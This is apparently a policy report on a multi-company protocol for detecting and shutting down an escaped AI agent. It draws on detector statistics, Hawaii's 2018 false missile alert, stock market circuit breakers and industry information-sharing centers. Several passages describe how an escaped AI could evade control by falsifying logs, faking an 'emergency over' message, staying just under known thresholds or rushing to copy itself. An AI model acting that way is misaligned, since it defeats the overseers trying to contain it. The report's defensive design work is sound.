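Requiring detectors to agree can provide better evidence. If three detectors each have the error rates above and err independently, the chance that at least two give a false alarm on the same day is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The chance that at least two detect a real emergency is 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.95³, or 99.3%.

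| Rule for raising an alarm | Emergencies detected | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only detector fires | 95% | 3.7 a year | 0.9% |
| Any one of three fires | 99.99% | 11 a year | 0.3% |
| Two of three agree | 99.3% | One in 9 years | 25% |
| All three agree | 86% | One in 2,700 years | 99% |

Requiring two of the three detectors to agree reduces both false alarms and missed emergencies compared with using a single detector. With a 25% chance that the emergency is real, a broad shutdown is worthwhile as long as q is above 4%. If all three must agree, false alarms almost disappear, but the members miss about one emergency in seven. They could isolate the suspect machines when any detector fires and consider a broad shutdown when two agree.

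The improvement depends on the detectors' false alarms being independent. If all three detectors read the same log, one faulty entry sets them all off, and the members are back to 3.7 false alarms a year and a 0.9% chance that any given alarm is real. If only a tenth of each detector's false alarms come from a fault that affects all three, the two-of-three rule gives a false alarm about every two years instead of every nine, and the chance that an alarm is real falls from 25% to about 7%.

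A shared source can also make all the detectors miss the same emergency. If the security team, auditor and insurer in the colocation case all rely on the firm's logs, they look like three separate observers, but the agent can deceive all of them by falsifying those logs. Asking more people to approve a shutdown does not help, because they would all be looking at the same bad evidence.

Somani and colleagues found that detection currently relies on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, with little validation by independent evaluators. A joint protocol could draw on a wider range of evidence. The developer can watch the model's behavior, a host or network carrier can look for unexplained machines or large outgoing transfers, and victims can report intruders. When two reports arrive, the duty desk should trace each to its origin, because a hospital's report and a cloud company's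 report may both come from the same security firm's bulletin.

The calculation assumes that these sources report on the same day, but a host might notice a suspicious transfer within minutes while a victim takes a week to discover the break-in. Waiting for a second source could then do more harm than a false alarm, which is another reason to let one source justify a brief isolation.

### Hawaii's false missile alert

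On January 13, 2018, people across Hawaii received a false warning that a ballistic missile was approaching and that this was not a drill. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and telephone networks, investigated, and Wiley (2018) gave the commissioners a detailed timeline in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*.

At 8:05 a.m., a supervisor at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency started an unannounced drill during a shift change. He called the warning officers, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but also contained the sentence "this is not a drill", which belonged in the script for a real attack. The incoming shift's supervisor had misunderstood who would take part and was not there to oversee the drill.

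Three warning officers heard the recording. The one at the alert terminal later wrote that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise". At 8:07 he chose the live alert from a menu that listed live and test messages together. The confirmation prompt had the same wording for live alerts and tests, and he clicked "yes".

No rule required a second person to approve the Hawaii missile alert. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate committee that a second sign-off would have prevented the mistake, because the other two officers knew it was an exercise. But all three had heard the same recording. If it had left out the word "exercise", all three might have believed it, and a second sign-off would have added nothing. A call back to Pacific Command would have been an independent check, because Pacific Command already knew there was no missile.

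The agency recognized the mistake almost immediately but took much longer to correct it. Its director told the governor at 8:09 that the alert was false. At 8:12, staff canceled the alert, which stopped equipment from sending it again but did not remove it from people's phones or tell them they were safe. The agency posted a correction on social media at 8:20. The governor could not share it until 8:24 because he did not know his Twitter password. Meanwhile, callers jammed the agency's phone lines.

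At 8:27, staff met to discuss how to send a correction through the alert system. They called the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), got through on the second try and agreed on the right kind of message in 45 seconds. The correction went out at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. The Hawaii agency had refined its drill checklist over months, but it included no step for correcting a false alert. According to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the alert and the delay.

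A shutdown protocol could fail in the same way. If the duty desk withdrew a mistaken notice, members that had not yet acted would not act, but those that had already disconnected a customer might wait for further instructions. The protocol therefore needs a separate message that tells members to reconnect. The desk should write this message in advance, send it over the same channel as the original notice, and keep a list of which members have disconnected which customers. Hawaii's agency later prepared a correction template and began requiring two officers to validate every alert and test.

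Fast cancellation also lowers the threshold for acting. Suppose the $5 billion cost of a broad shutdown builds up evenly over a day. If the members can recognize a false alarm and reconnect everyone within two hours, the mistake costs only about $0.4 billion. The threshold then falls from 1% to about 0.08%, and a single detector's alarm is enough. Members who have rehearsed reconnection can act on much weaker evidence, provided customers' systems restart as quickly as the members reconnect them.

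An escaped AI that cannot stop a shutdown notice might instead send a false message saying that the emergency is over. The desk should therefore authenticate a cancellation as carefully as an alarm, and members should call back to confirm it before reconnecting a system that might still be dangerous.

The Hawaii alert also began as a drill, and a joint protocol would need drills too. Wiley found that Hawaii ran an unusual number of unannounced drills, while other agencies normally scheduled theirs. Hawaii's software also used one interface and one login for tests and live alerts, though the common practice was to separate them. The FCC's final recommendations included dropping the phrase "This is not a drill" from exercises, according to KALW's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018). Fox News' *Hawaii's false missile alert leads to new recommendations* reports that the Department of Homeland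 Security's inspector general wanted alert software to include preview and cancel functions. For a shutdown protocol, the safest arrangement would be a test system that cannot send commands to live equipment. Members could then run unannounced drills with little risk of a real shutdown.

Once the agency sent the Hawaii alert, the four national wireless carriers passed it on within seconds, and McGinnis noted that the system gave them no discretion to question alerts. That makes sense for a missile warning, because minutes matter and the message itself does not switch anything off. A shutdown notice can cause harm as soon as a company obeys it, so members should be able to question a request for a broad shutdown, even if they isolate individual machines automatically.

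### How false alarms weaken compliance

With a single detector, members would receive about 105 false alarms for every real one. Technicians might see only one real emergency in a career. They would have good reason to suspect that the next notice was also false, and some would start waiting to see what other companies did.

Officials had the same worry after the Hawaii alert. In a statement that day, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) acknowledged that false alarms can erode public confidence. Lisa Fowlkes, the head of the FCC's public safety bureau, told a House subcommittee that "this cry of 'wolf' damaged the credibility of alert messaging". But both were giving their judgment, and neither measured whether people in Hawaii ignored later warnings, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

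Even a modest loss of trust could matter when several companies have to act together. In the earlier example of five hosting companies, a shutdown works only if all five take part. If each is 95% likely to obey a notice, the chance that all do is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If false alarms reduce each company's likelihood of obeying to 80%, the chance that all do falls to 33%, and the threshold for a broad shutdown rises from 1.3% to about 3%. Each false alarm therefore makes it harder to justify acting on the next alarm, an effect that the basic rule leaves out.

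The members could keep their staff attentive by sending fewer notices to fewer people. Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, described new rules requiring wireless carriers to aim alerts at the affected area and overshoot it by no more than a tenth of a mile. She expected people to take alerts more seriously, and opt out less often, if the alerts were relevant to them. This is another reason for the duty desk to notify only the companies whose equipment an agent is using. The desk could also label early warnings clearly, so that staff do not confuse a request to check their logs with an instruction to disconnect someone.

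As with compensation, the rules should not make companies afraid to report honestly. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* cautions that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. A protocol could go further and protect honest reports by contract.

Before connecting any trigger to a shutdown, the members could run it silently for a year. Only a small review team would see the alarms, so night staff would not learn to ignore them. A detector with a 1% daily false-alarm rate should raise three or four false alarms in that year, so the team could tell from a much higher count that the detector was much worse than its designers believed.

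The trial could not confirm that two-of-three agreement produces only one false alarm in nine years, because a year with none would be compatible with a true rate of up to about three a year at the usual 95% confidence level. But it could show that the detectors are not independent. If they were independent, the chance of two or more joint false alarms in the first year would be less than 1%. If two or more did occur, the members would need to find what the detectors had in common before relying on their agreement.

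## What stock market circuit breakers show about automatic halts

Stock exchanges have nearly forty years of experience with automatic halts, which the members would not get from a year of silent testing. The exchanges' circuit breakers halt trading across many competing companies when prices fall by a set amount, without anyone having to declare an emergency first. Gruetzemacher's proposal for handling AI accidents uses both the name and the idea.

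### A trigger that took 25 years to settle

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, lost about 34% of its value in the first 19 days of October 1987, according to GAO, the audit agency of Congress. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), a commission President Reagan appointed under the banker Nicholas Brady, studied the crash for two months.

Today's coordinated halts originated in the Brady report on the 1987 crash. WatersTechnology's *Brady Panel Recommendations Leave Room For Interpretation* summarized the report's theme as the idea that stocks, options and futures are one market. Investors made the fall worse when halts, overloaded systems or unanswered telephones cut them off from part of that market. The commission still recommended circuit breakers, but ones that would stop the related markets together, because a halt on one exchange leaves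 anxious investors free to sell on another. The argument for a joint shutdown protocol is similar, since an AI that loses one host may continue on another.

The exchanges adopted their first circuit breaker rule in 1988 and set its thresholds in Dow points, so as the index rose, the same point drop became a smaller percentage fall. On October 27, 1997, a drop of 350 points, only about 4.5%, stopped trading for half an hour. When trading resumed, the Dow quickly lost another 200 points, and the exchanges closed early. They then switched to percentages, but the first threshold, 10%, proved too high. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% within the day, and the breaker did not fire. *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers*, published by the US stock exchange IEX, reports a consensus afterwards that it should have. The present, lower thresholds took effect in April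 2013, two months later than the SEC, the US securities regulator, had first announced.

The exchanges first set a trigger that was too sensitive, then one that was not sensitive enough, even though they had decades of daily prices to test it on. The members of a shutdown protocol would have no such data, so they should expect to get their first thresholds wrong. They should also avoid fixed quantities that go out of date, such as a number of machines that is alarming in 2026 but ordinary in 2028.

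### The current US rule

The market-wide breaker now depends on how far the S&P 500, a broader index of large companies, has fallen since the previous day's close. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a US government guide for investors, sets out the three levels. The index closed at 7,297.07 on Friday, December 4, 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Based on that close, the thresholds for the next trading day are as follows.

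| Fall in the S&P 500 | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6,786.28 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 6,348.45 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | 5,837.66 | Closed for the day | Closed for the day |

The first two levels can each halt trading only once a day. If the index falls 7%, recovers and falls 7% again, trading continues.

Trades in a single stock must also stay within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way, so a stock that has averaged $100 can trade between $95 and $105. If the price reaches the edge and doesn't move back within 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The bands are wider for smaller and cheaper stocks, and for many stocks they double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

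Because the band moves with the price, this rule responds only to sudden moves. A stock could lose 30% over a day without triggering a pause. The market-wide rule measures from a fixed point, so a slow fall can trigger it too. An AI trigger would need both kinds of limit. If it measured only how many machines an agent had taken over in the past hour, an agent that spread slowly could continue indefinitely without setting it off.

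### What happened when trading stopped

On May 6, 2010, a five-second halt helped stop a crash in the main S&P 500 futures contract. Share prices were collapsing for no obvious reason when, at 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the contract. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the futures price began to recover. But the pause did not apply to individual stocks. Many of them kept falling for several minutes, and a few traded for a cent. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades, and regulators introduced the single-stock limits in response.

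Those limits caused trouble on August 24, 2015, when US regulators counted 1,278 pauses in 471 stocks and funds. Many of the pauses affected exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares but trade like a single one. Traders work out what a fund is worth from the prices of the shares it holds. They could not do this while some of those shares were paused or had not yet opened, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth. Each pause followed the rule, but nobody had designed the pauses to work together. Cloud companies that isolate machines one by one could have a similar problem if one company's monitoring runs on machines that another has just disconnected.

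China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From January 1, 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300 index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On January 4, the first day of trading, the index hit both thresholds, hitting the second within minutes of trading resuming. On January 7 it hit both again, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

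Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the US market-wide breaker had fired only once, in 1997, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. It then fired four times in ten days, each time at the 7% level.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of halt | Change in the S&P 500 over the whole day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
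| 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

On three of the four days, the market closed below the level at which it had halted. In the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), the exchanges and their advisers from investment firms still concluded that the breaker had worked as intended. Its purpose is to give people time to think, which doesn't require prices to recover. More than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading on time, and their prices fluctuated less from second to second after trading resumed. However, the exchanges were judging their own rule, and prices might have steadied without the halts.

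*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* gives a more mixed account of the same four halts. Immediately after trading resumed, prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider. But trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest.

In April 2025, during a sell-off over US tariffs, the S&P 500 fell almost 6% in one day without triggering the breaker. South Korea has had far more halts. Its exchange stops trading for 20 minutes after a fall of 8% or 15% and closes the market after a fall of 20%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The main Kospi index crossed the first threshold on July 28, 2026, and again the next day, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). On October 15 the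 exchange halted both the Kospi and the smaller Kosdaq market, according to Silva's *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (2026). The halt on November 6, three minutes after the market opened, was the exchange's tenth of the year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

South Korea also has a milder measure, the "sidecar", which stops computerized program trading for five minutes when futures prices move sharply. Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, counted 49 on the Kospi by late September, compared with 26 in all of 2008, during the global financial crisis. The thresholds date from 2001. Im notes that the mechanism cannot easily distinguish a real threat to the market from a brief imbalance caused by one large trade. Soon after the Brady report, Gould (1988), a US Treasury official, warned that narrow limits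 that shut markets frequently were a self-defeating cure.

Ten halts did not remove the cause of the volatility in Korean shares. After the two halts in July, the government planned to cap how much of their portfolios small investors could hold in funds that use borrowing to magnify gains and losses, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea steps up leverage ETF curbs after market rout* (2026).

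Across these episodes, halts seem to have helped most when the trading system was malfunctioning. In 2010, no news justified the collapse, and a five-second halt gave buyers enough time to notice. In March 2020, investors had good reason to think companies were worth less, and a pause could not change that. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023), a computer simulation study, similarly found that a halt did better than a simple price limit only when mistaken orders caused the fall and the rule applied to individual stocks. This fits Gruetzemacher's view that automatic breakers suit accidents among AI systems better than a hostile AI, since a 15-minute pause would not remove the hostility.

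### The magnet effect

A circuit breaker may also cause the price drop that triggers it. Investors who expect trading to stop may sell early to avoid being locked in, which pushes the price down to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect, and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the best-known theory of it in 1994. In his model, a halt that follows a fixed rule gives traders a reason to rush their orders in at the same time, which makes prices more volatile before the halt and the halt itself more likely.

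In a hypothetical example, a fund has to sell $1 million of shares today. Selling in a hurry would cost it $10,000 in worse prices, but being caught in a halt would cost it $50,000 because it could not make a payment on time. It therefore sells immediately if it thinks a halt is more than 20% likely (10/50).

Suppose the index moves at random, with a standard deviation of s over the rest of the day. If it is d percentage points above the threshold, the chance that it gets there is about

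P = 2 × (1 − Φ(d/s))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Let s be 3 points and the threshold a 7% fall. When the index is down 2%, P is about 10% and the fund waits. When the index is down 4%, P is about 32% and the fund sells. If enough funds do the same and push the index down another 1.5 points, P rises to about 62%, and more cautious investors start selling too.

Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing reach a similar result through a different mechanism, in a model with optimistic and pessimistic investors. The optimists borrow to buy more shares. They can't sell during a halt, so as one approaches they reduce their borrowing by selling to the pessimists, who will pay only a lower price. The breaker narrows the day's price range, but it lowers share prices and makes them more volatile near the threshold. This happens even when investors act rationally, because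 the breaker creates the risk they are trying to reduce.

Evidence for the magnet effect in real markets is mixed. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists 33 studies, of which 21 found the effect and 12 did not. The positive results come mostly from shares, and studies of futures markets find it less often. The count doesn't settle whether the effect exists, because many of the studies concern daily price limits on single stocks in a handful of countries. Hardly any concern market-wide halts, which are rare.

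Goldstein and Kavajecz studied the market-wide halt on the New York Stock Exchange on October 27, 1997. In the nine minutes before the index neared the threshold, investors canceled an unusual number of large orders to buy, which would have made each sale move the price further. Sifat and Mohamad list one study that found a magnet effect in China's two days of halts in January 2016 and another that did not, though that case looks even clearer than New York's. The effect is hard to establish because nobody can observe the same day without a breaker. Prices that fall quickly toward a threshold might have fallen just as quickly without it.

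Some researchers have found the opposite effect. Arak and Cook found that prices of US Treasury bond futures tended to turn back slightly as they neared the limit. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) reports that in March 2020 traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The federation represents the companies that run circuit breakers, but the larger problem is that its researchers had little time to observe trading before the halts. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second. Only the March 18 halt followed the situation the theory describes, with the market drifting down toward the threshold for two hours.

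The magnet effect is therefore probably real in some markets, but its size is unknown. It would also depend on how much people lose by being caught in a halt, and members of a shutdown protocol could influence that loss.

### What a shutdown protocol could borrow

Because everyone in the market knows the rule beforehand, a broker cannot complain that an exchange singled it out, and an exchange doesn't have to justify a halt while prices are collapsing. A public rule for AI shutdowns could similarly have shortened the hours-long argument over Fable in June 2026.

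The halt is also automatic, so the US stock market could stop one second after opening on March 16, 2020. But one important participant, CME, had to halt futures trading manually. It did not receive the stock exchanges' data feed, so its staff waited for an announcement on a conference call and stopped trading about a minute later. Some 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. The delay was only a minute because the New York Stock Exchange had opened the call when a halt looked likely, before the index reached the threshold. A duty desk could likewise open a call as soon as an agent crosses a yellow line, so that the night staff of every affected company are already on the phone if it crosses the red one.

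Exchanges plan the reopening as carefully as the halt. Trading resumes at a known time through an auction, which collects orders and finds a single price for each stock. In March 2020, every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Preparing for a test in 2019 helped, because the exchanges discovered that they had different plans for opening on the day after a 20% fall. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020. They have since let futures resume trading five minutes before stocks to show where prices are heading. Members of a shutdown protocol could likewise reconnect a few closely watched machines before the rest.

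The fixed length of a trading halt is harder to copy. A market can safely reopen after 15 minutes without anyone knowing why it fell, because trading would halt again if prices fell to the next threshold. If an AI has escaped, reconnecting its machines on schedule could let it spread. The 24-hour limit on isolating a few machines is reasonable while the evidence is weak, because it forces someone to decide what to do next. Once investigators have confirmed a loss of control, the deadline should be for their next review rather than for reconnecting the machines.

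The thresholds also have to be far enough apart. China's were only two percentage points apart, while the first two US thresholds are six apart. Under the same assumptions as in the fund example, an index that reopens at the first threshold has about a 50% chance of reaching the second with China's thresholds and about a 5% chance with the US ones. A wider gap gives people time to react to the first halt before a second, harsher one begins. Similarly, a protocol should require much more evidence to suspend a whole region than to isolate one customer, so that the disruption from isolating the customer cannot trigger the regional suspension.

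### Where the comparison fails

The S&P 500 is a single public number, calculated every second, so exchanges can agree on whether it has fallen even if they disagree about what the fall means. Still, the Working Group wanted a second, independent organization to calculate the index as a backup. No comparable number exists for loss of control. Each company sees different evidence, and an agent may be able to falsify some of it. A stock market trigger also measures the price falls that exchanges want to limit, whereas unauthorized access is only a sign of danger. False alarms are therefore a much bigger problem for an AI trigger than for a stock market trigger.

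Stock exchanges also share a regulator, the SEC, which can approve a common rule for all of them and which asked them for a joint study after March 2020. Coordination has been weaker outside the SEC's authority. Futures have a different regulator, and their overnight limit was 5% until October 2020, when CME raised it to 7% to match the stock exchanges. A cloud company, a network carrier and an electric utility have no common regulator even within the United States, and an escaped agent may use hosts in several countries. A contract could replace some of what the SEC does, but only for the companies that sign it.

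The most important difference is that a halted exchange can't continue its trading elsewhere, while an AI with a copy on another host can keep working and may take the disconnection as a warning. Investors may try to sell in another market during a halt, which worried the Brady commission, but orders placed on the halted exchange wait in a queue. Exchanges can also cancel some trades that go through after a halt begins, whereas an AI's intrusion into a hospital can't be undone. In March 2020, exchanges canceled about 5,000 such options trades.

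### Acting just before the threshold

A known threshold could change how an AI, its operator and its customers behave. An AI that wants to keep running could respond in two ways, which roughly match the two findings about traders. It could hold back, like the traders in March 2020. For example, if the members isolate any agent that seizes 100 machines in an hour, it could stop at 99. Or, if it expects the members to isolate it soon anyway, it could rush to copy itself as widely as possible first. Rushing is worse, since holding back at least slows the damage. A protocol that began with a formal warning to the suspect system would encourage rushing.

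The members could make holding back less effective by varying the threshold. Suppose a computer picks a new secret threshold at random each day, from 60 to 140 machines an hour. An agent that stays at 99 then has about a 49% chance of setting off the alarm on any given day, and about a 97% chance over five days. To be safe it would have to stay below 60. Subrahmanyam suggested something similar for markets in 1997, adding an element of randomness so that informed traders could not plan around a halt. A random threshold would not stop an agent that has decided to rush. For that, the members would need to carry out the first isolation before the agent can learn that anyone suspects it.

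The operator of a suspect agent may have more to lose than any trader. If a rule gives the operator 30 minutes to show it has regained control, an honest one has good reason to shut the agent down early, but a less honest one might delete records or move the agent to a host outside the protocol. Members could reduce this temptation by treating early reports leniently, and by preserving logs and blocking large transfers from the suspect machines as soon as the 30 minutes begin.

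Customers could produce a magnet effect in the original sense. If hospitals and banks hear that a cloud region is close to a shutdown, many will try to copy their data and move to another provider within the same hour. This could overload the other provider. The copying would also look like the sudden outgoing transfers that the members' detectors are designed to flag, so it could help trigger the shutdown.

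Compensation would weaken this incentive. A customer with the same costs as the fund would lose $10,000 by moving in a hurry and $50,000 by being cut off, so it moves once it thinks a shutdown is more than 20% likely. If the members' insurance fund promises to cover half of the $50,000, that threshold rises to 40%. Isolating only the suspect machines would help even more, since most customers would then have no reason to move.

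Secret thresholds are easy to abuse, which is an argument for making the rule public. The members could publish the grounds for a shutdown, the steps and the appeals procedure, and keep only the detectors' exact settings private. If they recorded each day's settings in a sealed log before the day began, the panel that reviews disconnections could check that nobody had lowered a threshold to catch a particular company.

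## Whether competing companies share warnings and act on them together

Even with published grounds for a shutdown, each member would still have to tell its competitors about trouble on its own machines, and sometimes disconnect a paying customer because a competitor had reported trouble elsewhere. Companies have exchanged security warnings for more than 25 years, but they have much less experience acting on them jointly, and US law treats sharing warnings very differently from joint action.

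### How an information-sharing center works

In May 1998, President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, which encouraged the owners of critical infrastructure to set up a private center to collect and share warnings about threats to their systems. The directive left the design to the companies and suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a model. Each industry built its own Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC, instead of sharing a single center. Financial companies opened theirs, FS-ISAC, in 1999.

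A bank that finds malicious software on its network can report it to FS-ISAC under its own name or anonymously. Analysts check the report, look for a remedy and alert the other members. Anonymity matters because a bank that admits to a break-in could lose customers to the banks it is warning. Each warning carries a color that limits who may see it. Red warnings are only for the people in the exchange, amber for the recipient's organization and clients who need to know, green for the wider community, and clear for anyone. FS-ISAC also sets a threat level for the whole industry, from guarded to severe. For urgent alerts, it has used a system that contacts many members almost simultaneously and confirms delivery.

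The electricity center, E-ISAC, belongs to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which also writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid. Utilities might hide their mistakes from a center run by their enforcer, so E-ISAC's staff are barred from passing what they learn to NERC's enforcement staff. Some reports are compulsory. A NERC standard requires a utility to notify E-ISAC within an hour of determining that a reportable cyber incident has occurred, and by the end of the next day for an attempted one. The hour starts only when the utility makes that determination, so the rule doesn't limit how long detection can take.

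ISACs distribute warnings and advice, and members decide for themselves what to do. NERC's alerts, which have three levels, come closest to instructions. An "advisory" needs no reply, but a company that receives a "recommendation" or an "essential action" must report what it has done in response, though the alert does not oblige it to take the recommended step.

A shutdown protocol could include this duty to answer. In the earlier example of five hosting companies, each feared losing $10 million on a shutdown that the others would not join. Suppose every host must reply to a notice within ten minutes, and they disconnect only after all five have said they are ready. A host would then lose its $10 million for nothing only if another said it was ready but did not disconnect. One slow host could delay the rest, so this rule suits a broad shutdown better than isolating a few machines.

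### What happens when sharing is free and optional

The US government has made it free and simple for companies to share warnings. In 2016, the Department of Homeland Security opened Automated Indicator Sharing, a service through which computers exchange "indicators", such as the internet address of a server that attackers use. A participant's systems can then block that address automatically. But in mid-2018, Nextgov reported that only six organizations outside the federal government were contributing indicators, although about 190 had signed up.

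The department's inspector general found in September 2024 that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and that participation had fallen by more than half. Much of the drop in volume occurred because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns about moving its data into the system. The inspector general also faulted the department for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors. Volume recovered in 2024, according to a follow-up report. Because the total can change this much when one contributor leaves or returns, it is a poor measure of how widely companies share.

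Few members contribute because the sender bears the cost of a report that mostly benefits others. Suppose a report costs the sender $20,000 in staff and legal time and saves each of 50 other members $5,000. The group gains $230,000 overall, but the sender loses $20,000. It will report only if it expects useful warnings in return or fears losing access to them. Making the service free and protecting senders from lawsuits lowers the cost of reporting but provides neither incentive. A smaller center can exclude members that never contribute, as long as its staff know who sent each report, even if the other members don't.

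Warnings can also work as intended without ending the attack. In September 2012, FS-ISAC raised its threat level from elevated to high as attackers flooded US banks' websites with traffic. Banks shared what they had seen so that others could prepare. The campaign continued into 2013 and, according to a later US indictment, involved 46 victims and at least 176 days of attacks. Much of the traffic came from hijacked web servers whose owners were not members of FS-ISAC. FS-ISAC could help a bank block traffic from those servers, but someone else had to clean or disconnect them. The hospitals in the colocation case would be in the same position as the banks.

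Carnegie Endowment's *Incident Handling Procedures* notes that contracts between cloud companies and their customers settle who responds to an incident, and that no widely accepted template exists. It mentions the Cloud Security Alliance's CloudCISC, a sharing center for cloud providers, but cautions that some members of such programs may contribute more than others. When a customer rents bare infrastructure, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends that the customer and provider respond jointly. A joint response would fail in the colocation case because the agent is deceiving the customer.

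### AI companies' arrangements so far

Several AI arrangements copy parts of the ISAC model, and all of them are voluntary.

| Arrangement | Latest known state | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | In use since March 2025 | Developers exchange flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities |
| AI-ISAC | Planned, with no timeline in February 2026 | Warnings about AI security across all infrastructure sectors |
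| Gold Eagle | Receiving reports since July 2026 | Finding and patching software vulnerabilities |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange | Announced in August 2026 | Exchange of security findings |
| ANCHOR-CI | Successor to a council closed in 2025 | Meetings between government and infrastructure companies |

Before its members signed an information-sharing agreement, the Frontier Model Forum had arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's threat reports, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement limits shared material to nine uses, all related to safety or security. Members could use the material to prepare for an escaped agent, but the agreement does not create a shared plan for doing so.

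The Forum reports that sharing has led to concrete improvements at member companies. Its progress update doesn't include how many warnings are shared, how quickly, or by how many members, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Forum has avoided the imbalance in the government's program. The Forum also advises against letting voluntary sharing trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less. A duty desk would need to take similar care with early warnings, or members would hold them back until they were certain.

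The AI-ISAC would be the first such center for a technology instead of an industry. President Trump's AI Action Plan assigned its creation to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI testing center and the national cyber director, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Its cross-industry scope would suit a shutdown protocol, because a developer, a data center and a utility could all receive the same warning. But its planned role is to inform companies, so each would still decide for itself whether to disconnect.

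Gold Eagle has a more operational role. Besides receiving reports, it is supposed to coordinate vulnerability scanning and decide which patches come first, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Its staff and contacts could help a duty desk. But patching a vulnerability may not shut out an agent that is already inside a computer, because the agent may have created new credentials.

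The Open Secure AI Alliance, which includes Nvidia and Microsoft, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, describes SAFE as a plan for exchanging threat intelligence about AI agents.

ANCHOR-CI replaces the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, through which companies and officials had met since 2006. The Department of Homeland Security closed that council in March 2025. Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, said in February that the new framework would allow working groups on particular topics and include operators that had no clear place in the old council. Data center companies could use such a group to work out a protocol with carriers and utilities.

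Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that in October three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents with rogue AI agents. Such guidance could give companies the common vocabulary they would need before making commitments to one another.

### A protocol that competitors have activated

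Social media companies offer a closer precedent for joint action. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. In March 2019, a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and copies spread across competing platforms faster than any one company could remove them. GIFCT responded by creating the Content Incident Protocol.

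GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol* lists four conditions, all of which had to be met:

- a real-world terrorist, violent extremist or mass violence event
- live or recorded video by the attacker or an accomplice
- footage of murder or attempted murder
- distribution on members' platforms, or so widely online that this seemed inevitable

A person can check most of the conditions by watching the video, just as a company could check the access trigger for an AI on its own machines. GIFCT's Operating Board made the formal decision. Members then added "hashes" of the material to a shared database. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a file that lets a platform recognize a copy without receiving the video. GIFCT rehearsed the protocol twice in 2019, at Europol's headquarters and in Wellington.

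In September 2022, for example, a gunman in Memphis, Tennessee, livestreamed part of a series of shootings. GIFCT was already exchanging information with its members when it activated the protocol at 9:06 p.m. Eastern time. It alerted all members, the US government and its own independent advisory committee, and opened the database to hashes of the attacker's video. It ended the activation at 3:04 p.m. the next day, after members had reported on how often people were still trying to upload new versions. According to GIFCT (2022), a debrief afterward raised the question of whether the database should include footage from mass violence with no identified extremist ideology.

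The three activations below differed greatly in scale.

| Attack | Length of activation | Material added to the database |
|---|---|---|
| Buffalo, May 2022 | About 26 hours | About 870 distinct items |
| Memphis, September 2022 | About 18 hours | About 50 distinct items |
| Louisville, April 2023 | About 16 hours | 3 hashes of one video |

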